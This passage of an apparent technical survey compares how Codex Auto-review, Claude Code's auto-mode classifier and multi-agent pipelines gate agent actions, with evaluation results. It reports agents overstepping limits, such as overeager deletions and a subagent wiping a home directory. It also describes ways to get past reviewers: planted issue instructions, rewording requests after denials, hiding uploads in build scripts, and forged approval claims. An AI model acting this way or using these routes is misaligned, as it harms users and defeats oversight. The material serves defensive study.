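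In the planted-upload example, the main agent would request network access to send the configuration file. The reviewer could detect that the user asked only for a bug fix and that the upload instruction came from an issue. If the reviewer denies the request, it returns its reasons, and Codex instructs the main agent not to pursue the same result another way. The agent can continue with a safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

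A fixed check limits how often the agent can retry after a denial. In the version OpenAI documented in May 2026, Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. One approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so without the second limit an agent could keep trying indefinitely by making harmless requests between forbidden ones.

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about the settings, since turning it on leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. But each approval still lets an action through that the sandbox would have blocked. For a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, the decision can be written as

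runs(a) = not forbidden(a) and (allowed(a) or approved(a, c))

Here a is the command, prefix rules determine "forbidden" and "allowed", and "approved" is the reviewer's judgement given the transcript c. Because of the "or", a mistaken approval lets a harmful command out of the sandbox unless a rule forbids it. The reviewer is therefore part of the TCB for any guarantee about what happens outside the sandbox. In the default mode, the user takes the reviewer's place.

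### Why OpenAI separated the two roles

The main agent's training rewards completing the user's task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle to overcome. A reviewer with no task to finish isn't under the same pressure. Giving the approval decision to a separate reviewer also makes it easier to measure how well the approval policy works and to improve it without changing how the main agent writes code.

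Separating the main agent from the reviewer gives less protection than Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys held by different parties. Both are Codex agents, and the transcript passed to the reviewer can include the outsider's text. An instruction that misled the main agent might so mislead the reviewer too, although the reviewer has a narrower task and a policy that warns about such cases.

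The case for replacing the user rests on how people behave when Codex keeps interrupting them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some switch to full access, while others approve commands they don't understand or have stopped reading. A sizable minority at OpenAI had written a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users there had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access.

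A stricter reviewer may not be safer, because people can turn it off. In a post about its code-review agent, a different product, OpenAI says it accepted somewhat lower recall to avoid false alarms, since users bypass slow or noisy checks. Auto-review has to make the same trade-off, and its evaluations measure both recall and false alarms.

### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the internal deployment with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

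In manual approval mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review reduced that to three, a factor of 240 in this snapshot, while the authors estimate a factor of roughly 200 in general. The ratios depend on the kind of work and how the sandbox is set up. A team that often installs new packages, for instance, would presumably send more requests across the boundary.

The snapshot is good evidence that Auto-review removes interruptions. It provides little evidence about safety, because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused, or whether all seven denials were necessary. It also can't show what happened in the 9,280 actions the reviewer never saw. If one of them had altered Prettier, it would appear in the snapshot as an ordinary action inside the sandbox.

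### What the evaluations measured

The reviewer in the April evaluations ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what the user intended. They measured usability on internal traffic from March 2026 and safety on both existing and synthetic tests. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denied, so the false-negative rate is 100% minus recall.

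| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval of real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% |
| Approval across all actions, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Recall on synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Recall on synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| Recall on synthetic prompt injections, all kinds of attack | 90.2% |
| Recall on MonitoringBench [Hard] | 96.1% |

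The 99.1% figure is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer also approved. If all the users were right, the reviewer wrongly blocked the other 0.9%. But the same researchers think users approve some commands without understanding them, so a few of those denials may have been correct. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so the figure means little without a measure of recall. The 99.93% figure is higher mainly because it counts the many actions that needed no review.

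An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user wanted, without an attacker's involvement. The test covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The reviewer missed 9.7% of these cases. How serious this weakness is depends on how common such actions are, which the test doesn't show.

For prompt injection, the 99.3% recall figure covers attacks that run an outsider's code, extract secrets or upload data to an outside server. Recall drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. If the five categories were equal in size, average recall on those last two would be about 77%, but Trębacz and colleagues don't give the sizes, so the real figure could be quite different. They say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That explanation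 may be reasonable, but it means the score depends on a judgement about severity as well as on whether the reviewer recognises an attack.

The MonitoringBench figure is harder to compare with the others because it counts a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. The rejection could come after the harmful step or concern a different action.

### What synthetic cases can show

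OpenAI needed synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in its internal traffic. A random sample of a few hundred requests might contain none, so a reviewer could score well just by approving ordinary work. Synthetic cases supply many examples of a known danger, each with an intended answer. Researchers can use them to compare models or versions of the policy, and to find the kinds of action that the reviewer handles badly.

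They can't show how often those dangers arise in practice. They also cover only what their writers thought of, while an attacker can study the open-source reviewer policy and keep changing an attack until it works. Human and automated testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues describe these findings only in general terms and give no success rate, so it's unclear how much effort an attacker would need.

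Repeated attempts can also raise the risk. If a harmful request had a 9.7% chance of getting through each time, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts got through would be about 26%. Real attempts aren't independent. A reviewer that refused an upload once will probably refuse the same upload again, which would make the chance lower than 26%. But the main agent receives the reasons for each denial and could use them to word the next request more convincingly. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer, and it stops an agent after repeated denials for the same reason.

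The evaluations show that the reviewer catches many dangerous actions. They don't compare it with people judging the same cases, so they don't show whether it catches more than an attentive or a tired user would.

### Giving up determinism for expressivity

Trębacz and colleagues say that, compared with traditional security systems, Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". A fixed check can test only the conditions its author specified, such as whether a command begins with certain words or an address is on a list. The reviewer can apply a rule that nobody has translated into such conditions, for example that the agent may delete something only if the user clearly wanted it gone.

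Suppose a developer asks Codex to remove an old test database, and Codex asks to run the command that deletes it. In another session, the developer asks why a test is failing, and Codex decides to delete the same database and start again. If the two commands are identical, a prefix rule would allow both, forbid both, or send both to an approver. The reviewer can use the conversation to allow the requested deletion and refuse the other.

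But the conversation can also mislead the reviewer. A change in wording may change its answer, and so may an outsider's text in a tool result. Text that the user has pasted in raises the same problem as in ACE and PerMIT, and the reviewer has to judge whether the user meant to authorise the instructions it contains. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem requires a gate without a language model, so it can't apply to these decisions. Testing can show only how often the reviewer was right on particular cases.

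OpenAI says Auto-review isn't a deterministic guarantee, and it doesn't expect systems of this kind to provide one. In its documentation, it advises users to handle routine requests by adjusting the sandbox or writing narrow rules, such as one for "cargo test", which runs a Rust project's tests. With a good rule, a recurring request gets a predictable answer instead of going to the reviewer.

OpenAI also doesn't present Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intent. Such a model could do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed, or make a harmful request look routine. For example, it might add an upload to a build script and later ask to run the build with network access. The reviewer could detect this by reading the script, but it rarely does its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues recommend other methods for this threat, including monitoring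 the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), which the reviewer doesn't see.

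## Claude Code: fixed rules, a classifier and the human approver

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox and uses a reviewer only when the agent requests to leave it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run without a sandbox, so it needs another way to decide which commands may run on a developer's machine. Manual mode requires the user's approval for most shell commands, file edits and network requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier makes these decisions instead of the user. Fixed rules still decide whether many actions may run before they reach the classifier.

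### The order of decisions

According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, Claude Code checks each action in auto mode in a fixed order, and the first matching step decides. Permission rules come first. They match patterns, such as commands that begin with "npm test". A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent use read-only tools and edit files in the project folder. It makes exceptions for a list of protected files and for the first read outside the project, which needs the user's consent. Everything else, including most shell commands and calls to external services, goes to the classifier.

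In the Codex example, an issue contains a planted instruction to upload a configuration file. Given the same issue, Claude Code reads it and edits the source code without review. If it then proposes the upload and no permission rule matches, the command goes to the classifier along with the developer's request for a bug fix. The classifier's default rules prohibit sending sensitive data to outside servers, so it should block the command. Without a sandbox like Codex's to block the connection, one mistake by the classifier lets the file out.

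If Claude Code recognises that a command would delete a critical location, such as the user's home directory, no allow rule can approve the command. By default, auto mode asks the user in the terminal and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Claude Code doesn't recognise every such command, and those it misses get no special treatment.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach. Claude Code resumes permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It also refuses an action if the classifier doesn't return a usable verdict.

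### Which rules an exception can lift

The classifier has its own rules, written in ordinary prose. Anthropic's configuration guide ranks them in four tiers. A hard-deny rule blocks an action whatever the user wants. A soft-deny rule also blocks, but an allow exception can lift it, and so can a user's message that specifically describes the action. If H and S mean that a hard-deny or soft-deny rule covers action a, E that an exception covers it, and U that the user explicitly asked for it, then

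blocked(a) = H(a) or (S(a) and not E(a) and not U(a))

A model evaluates all four terms of the formula rather than applying a fixed check, so a hard-deny rule overrides the user's wishes only when the classifier detects that the rule applies.

| Rule | What evaluates it | What can lift it in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in an administrator's managed settings | Ordinary code | Nothing |
| Ask rule | Ordinary code | The user, at the prompt |
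| Classifier's hard-deny rule | A model | Nothing, though the user can leave auto mode |
| Classifier's soft-deny rule | A model | An allow exception or an explicit request |

Administrators and developers can both add entries to the classifier's lists. A developer can't remove an administrator's entry, but can add an allow exception that overrides an administrator's soft-deny rule. In Redpanda's proxy, by contrast, an agent's builder can never restore what the data owner withheld. An organisation that wants a limit developers can't override in Claude Code has to use deny rules in managed settings. A mod (add-on code that a user installs) can approve some of the calls that match deny rules set elsewhere.

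Deny rules also can't express much of what organisations want to forbid. Many projects keep written instructions for the agent in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in such files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. This figure is too high, because human annotators confirmed only about a third of the matches they checked. No permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because a pattern doesn't inspect the content of a commit. A pattern can also miss the same command written differently, so an ask rule for "git push" doesn't match when an option comes between the two words.

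The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so a rule there can influence both the agent and the classifier. Rules that a user states in conversation work the same way. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortening removes the message, the ban is lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

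### Broad permissions and the agent's own settings

Allow rules take effect before the classifier sees a command, so a broad rule, such as the "python" rule that some OpenAI staff wrote for Codex, can make the classifier irrelevant. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that permit all shell commands, whole script interpreters or package managers' run commands, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by June. Many of these rules covered an interpreter or the whole shell.

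Narrow rules stay in force and can still let through a harmful option or file path that their author didn't foresee. A setting called classifyAllShell suspends these rules as well, but adds a delay to each command.

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, and an agent that can edit its own permission settings could defeat the rest of the design. Claude Code therefore excludes certain files from the project edits it automatically allows, including the .claude folder with its settings, Git's internal files, and shell startup scripts. In auto mode, a proposed write to any of these goes to the classifier even if an allow rule matches. The classifier also has default rules to stop the agent from operating Claude Code's own interface with simulated keystrokes, or from starting another agent that has neither a sandbox nor human approval.

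This protection is weaker than the one in Codex, where the operating system makes the .codex and .git folders read-only for sandboxed commands. In Claude Code, a learned classifier normally decides whether the agent may change the settings that govern it. Users can make the protection stricter by starting a session with the "--restricted" option, which stops the classifier from approving these changes.

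A repository may contain settings files that a stranger wrote, so Claude Code ignores classifier rules in a project's own settings files and doesn't let those files switch a session into auto mode. However, the classifier does read CLAUDE.md, which usually comes with the repository, so anyone who can change that file has some influence over the classifier.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the content of CLAUDE.md, and the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's prose or the results that tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains both omissions. The agent's prose might mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. Tool results can carry an outsider's instructions. In the example,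 the planted issue can mislead the agent, but its text never reaches the classifier. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, does receive relevant tool results.

The classifier often can't determine where a value came from, a limitation Anthropic accepted in return for resistance to injection. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. APPA and PerMIT keep provenance records to distinguish such cases.

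Anthropic also tested showing the classifier more or less of the transcript. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame the decision. Showing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

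Anthropic has since used trusted software to give the classifier some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account of it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs "git status" itself and shows the classifier what would be lost.

The agent still reads every tool result, so a separate probe scans the results first and adds a warning to any that look like an attack. The probe doesn't block them, so if the agent follows the planted instructions anyway, the classifier has to catch the resulting action.

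Without the other evidence, auto mode relies heavily on the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege various defences leave open, tested auto mode by using the system prompt to make the agent propose particular calls. When the researchers moved the same instructions into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but if the user pasted in a customer's email, auto mode may treat the customer's words as the user's request, as can happen in ACE.

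### The March 2026 figures

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first would block, and it examines the same material with written reasoning. In March, both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic evaluated them on three sets of actions.

| Set of actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
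|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic chose this balance because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

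The 17% figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases. The classifier missed about 9 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

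The synthetic set is large enough to give a narrow interval, about 4% to 7%. But it covers only synthetic leaks, so it doesn't show that the classifier is better at stopping real attackers than at stopping a well-meaning agent.

### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of a project's history, but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of remembered approvals applies here, although the classifier inferred the approval from the conversation and no software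 had stored it.

Better knowledge of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this fault, because the classifier has to decide whether a few casual words authorize a particular consequence, and people disagree about that too. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

To lift a soft block, the user must now name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough. The approval normally covers one action, much as in APPA. APPA's monitor compares the approved call with the proposed one in code, whereas Claude Code relies on its classifier, which got this judgement wrong in March.

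### How well people review commands

In Manual mode, the user is a trusted component. If the user approves a harmful command, only a deny rule or sandbox can stop it. PerMIT and Redpanda's proxy can also leave a decision to a person, but neither can ensure that the person pays attention.

Approving prompts without reading them is known as approval fatigue, and OpenAI also reported it among Codex users. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they look more closely at a plan than at a single command. But the two rates measure different things, because a user may reject a plan for being a poor way to do the job.

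To get better evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of them (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

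| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The table also shows that requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0%, for the classifier alone, to 89.6%.

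The gap is too large to blame on chance, but the setting may exaggerate it. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistaken approval didn't put their own code or a customer's data at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Developers who know a project well might notice a strange command more often. But they might also trust the agent more after months of uneventful approvals, so the study could instead understate the gap. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that did well in it. The comparison also leaves out false alarms.

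Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions involved people's own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. However, users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

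### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo then tested with a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

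The results on the unseen set are good evidence that the changes did more than block known examples. The 7% figure is less informative because it includes the attacks that Anthropic used to make the improvements. Anthropic describes the work as a joint pilot and published the results itself, but does not state who paid for the work.

Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with Codex in a test that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios containing text planted to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or steal credentials, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

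| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without the classifier. If the average covers the same three models, only about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about how Anthropic trained its models than about auto mode. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate by roughly two-thirds.

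The comparison is also unfair to Codex in one respect. The attacks came through browser tools that Trajectory Labs built and connected through MCP, and Codex's sandbox doesn't cover such tools. The test therefore left out Codex's main protection, along with the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, and the new version could change the result.

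No attack succeeded in 720 attempts per model, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. They weren't, because each scenario appears ten times. Counting each scenario once raises the upper limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could tune them against the model in use.

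### An independent test with ambiguous requests

An independent study of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), got a very different result. The study gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not its limits. For example, the user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when jobs with similar names belonged to other people. The requests covered cluster jobs, Git branches, stored files and running services. For each request, fixed rules defined which items the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a model compared each with those rules.

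| Actions | Dangerous ones allowed | Safe ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work in which somebody had noticed a problem, whereas Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which made the question of consent as hard as possible. Their result is consistent with Anthropic's own diagnosis that the classifier's failures in March were about consent.

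It also shows a drawback of hiding tool results from the classifier. The command to cancel a colleague's job differs from the command to cancel the user's own only by a few characters in the name. The owner's name was in the list of jobs that the agent read, but the classifier didn't receive that list. The classifier did somewhat better against commands with many targets, perhaps because these look risky even to a reviewer who doesn't know who owns what.

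The remaining difference comes from the order of decisions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the agent often edited a file in the project folder that recorded the system's state. Such edits skip the classifier because Anthropic reasons that a developer can review them later through version control. That reasoning is sound for source code but weaker for a file that controls running systems, because an edit may do harm before anyone reviews it. The benchmark probably overstates the problem for other projects, since it counted editing a local list of stored files as deleting the files. In many real projects, that edit would not delete them.

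Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks. The study ran each prompt once, with one model, in April 2026. A human annotator agreed with the judging model on 44 of 50 sampled actions, so errors in judging are unlikely to explain the result. The classifier has changed since then, and its current rules, for instance, require it to block commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named.

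### Sandboxes and classifiers

When auto mode launched, Willison (2026) raised the same objection to it as to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, he wrote that he remained unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI, because they are non-deterministic. He wanted a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also pointed out that the default exceptions let the agent install the packages a project lists, which gives no protection if one of those packages is malicious.

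The August figures partly changed Willison's view. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, asked for more independent confirmation, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Researchers have also reported ways around auto mode. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic responded to one report by calling the classifier a best-effort convenience and saying that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and network controls.

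Anthropic's public statements are close to Willison's position. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. In a later engineering article, Anthropic acknowledged that any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero, and said it had put most of its engineering effort into containment. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands. Anthropic explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with unrestricted access to either could get around the limit on the other.

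The sandbox and the classifier can work together. A sandboxed command has no network access by default. The agent names the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them along with the command, and approval opens only those hosts, for that command only. This resembles Codex's arrangement, in which a learned check reviews exceptions to a fixed restriction. By default, however, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the retry is approved. A strict mode removes that option.

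Somebody has to configure a sandbox for each new tool or service, and a sandbox can't determine what the user wanted. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A sandbox that let the agent reach the cloud account would have permitted either role, but the classifier blocked the action because it didn't match the request. Fixed limits are the better protection for anything that must never leave the machine. The classifier is more useful for actions inside those limits, where the alternative is usually approval by a tired user or no review at all.

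### Where auto mode is now the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan and cloud provider. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers the following week.

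Users and administrators can choose another default, and administrators can switch auto mode off. Claude Code starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules and, in recent versions, for scripted runs without an interactive user. In those scripted runs, it refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or program to grant it. A developer can still choose auto mode for such a run, but there may be no person to take over after repeated blocks. In March, Claude Code ended the run at that point. It now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working.

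## Systems of several agents: when one agent's approval should bind another

In some agent systems, one agent, the parent, splits a job into parts and starts a subagent for each. Suppose the assistant in the running example starts a subagent to mail the summary. The subagent receives the parent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so any task the parent sets looks fully authorised, as Anthropic explains for Claude Code. If the planted sentence has misled the parent into naming two recipients, nothing the subagent receives shows that the second address came from an issue.

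Checking each agent separately doesn't ensure that the whole system is safe. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-agent security as non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

### How authority grows without an attacker

Agents can exceed the authority a user gave them even without an attacker. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had the tool to fax it. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for hierarchies, where supervisors pass work down to the agents with tools. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three.

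The number of agents doesn't explain the increase, because networks of equal agents took reserved actions in only 0.7% of tasks. More than 70% of the lost restrictions were dropped at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. A strong lead agent didn't prevent this. Hierarchies led by GPT-5.6 Sol with cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, against 1.0% with Sol in every role and about 9% with Nano in every role. Sol often dropped the restriction when it restated the task, but as a worker it rarely took reserved actions even without the restriction. Xu and colleagues also cite an incident from July 2026, in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

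An extra agent doesn't necessarily add a check. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes replication, where a new agent can do alone what another could already do alone, from separation, where an action needs both agents. Codex's subagents inherit the main agent's permissions and approval settings. In the modes with approval, the main agent could bring about 53% of 599 tested outcomes alone, and so could each subagent. A reviewing agent restricts the others only if an action can't happen without its approval, and the restriction then depends on how the system verifies that approval.

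### Four agents and a forged approval

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the reviewing agent fails. The pipeline has four roles. The Supervisor is ordinary code that passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, and the Validator decides whether the requested action should go ahead. The Executor then carries it out on a database of headers from 1,000 real emails. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

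With the defences on, the Executor needs a signed token that is bound to one task and works only once, much like an approval in Agenra. The Executor also rechecks the permission with a policy oracle, code that looks up whether the policy allows this action on these records. The Validator's decision does not affect the oracle's result.

The researchers used two attacks. In the first, called memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything without calling the model and held the signing key, so it could produce valid tokens. In the second, they left the Validator intact but had the Researcher retrieve a document claiming that somebody had already approved the task. Each row below covers 180 trials, with 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks each run under three random seeds.

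| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Validator's review bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Validator replaced | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the review fails every time because the researchers removed it. The Executor carried out all 72 unsafe requests with the checks off and none with them on, although the Validator was just as compromised in both cases.

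The forged document made the Validator so strict that it refused about half of the legitimate tasks, but didn't get it to approve anything unsafe. The Executor's checks can't explain the drop from 59.3% to 49.1%, because they apply only after the Validator has approved. The planted claim was conspicuous, and a subtler one might have worked better.

To reduce these refusals, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval from the Researcher's summary. The share of safe tasks that were blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. However, the Validator now approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), and the Executor's checks stopped all three. These three cases are the experiment's only evidence of what happens when a working Validator makes a mistake, which is probably the more common situation in practice.

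### What a signature proves

The researchers then tested the token and the policy oracle separately against the replaced Validator, with 60 trials per condition and a single seed. The oracle stopped every unsafe action, but the token was no better than no defence because the attacker held the key.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the key approved this request and that nobody has altered the approval since. It doesn't show that the approver read the request or was right to approve it. If a system checks only signatures, anyone who holds the key gets all the power of the agent that acts on the approvals.

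Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, though the experiment didn't test this. The outsider in the running example can write "the Validator has approved this" in an issue but can't sign it. It is harder to stop an attack in which the issue misleads the Validator into signing, because the signature is then genuine. Only a check that doesn't rely on the Validator's judgement can stop the mail in that case.

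*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes group delegation, which is valid only if several parties approve. If two out of three must approve, an attacker would have to steal two keys. The extra signatures protect less against mistakes, because approvers that run on the same model may make the same ones, as PerMIT's reviewers could.

### A policy that copies the answers

The 0% in the second row shows that the Executor enforces the policy it has, but not that the policy can identify a dangerous action. As Safin and colleagues acknowledge, the oracle's policy in the main experiment copied the labels they used to mark each task as safe or unsafe, so the oracle refused exactly the tasks that counted as unsafe.

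The researchers repeated both attacks with an independent policy, a handwritten list of which actions may touch which records. The policy receives only the proposed action and the records concerned, not the labels. Again, no unsafe task got through. With the Validator replaced, the Executor also blocked no safe tasks. In the other attack, the Validator itself still refused many safe tasks (46.3%).

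This removes the circularity but is still weak evidence about policies in general, because the same group wrote both the handwritten list and the labels, and the two agreed on all 60 tasks. A company's policy would have to cover requests its author had never seen. The three seeds add little, because a lookup gives the same answer each time.

### AgentCap: handing on a limited token

In the pipeline, a compromised Validator could sign any request. *AgentCap* instead has a policy engine outside all the agents provide the first signature. The engine signs a token only after fixed checks, including whether the policy permits the agent's declared purpose and whether trusted text supports protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Its signature therefore means only that the policy allowed the request when the engine issued the token. A gateway in front of the tools verifies the token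 before each call.

An agent can pass a token to a subagent in the same session. Let a be the permitted action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed. The child's token, marked with primes, is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The parent agent signs the handover, but the gateway still checks the limits itself. It works back from the last token to the engine's original, confirming at each step that the signature is valid, that no limit has increased and that nobody has revoked the token. The policy must also list which types of agent may delegate to which.

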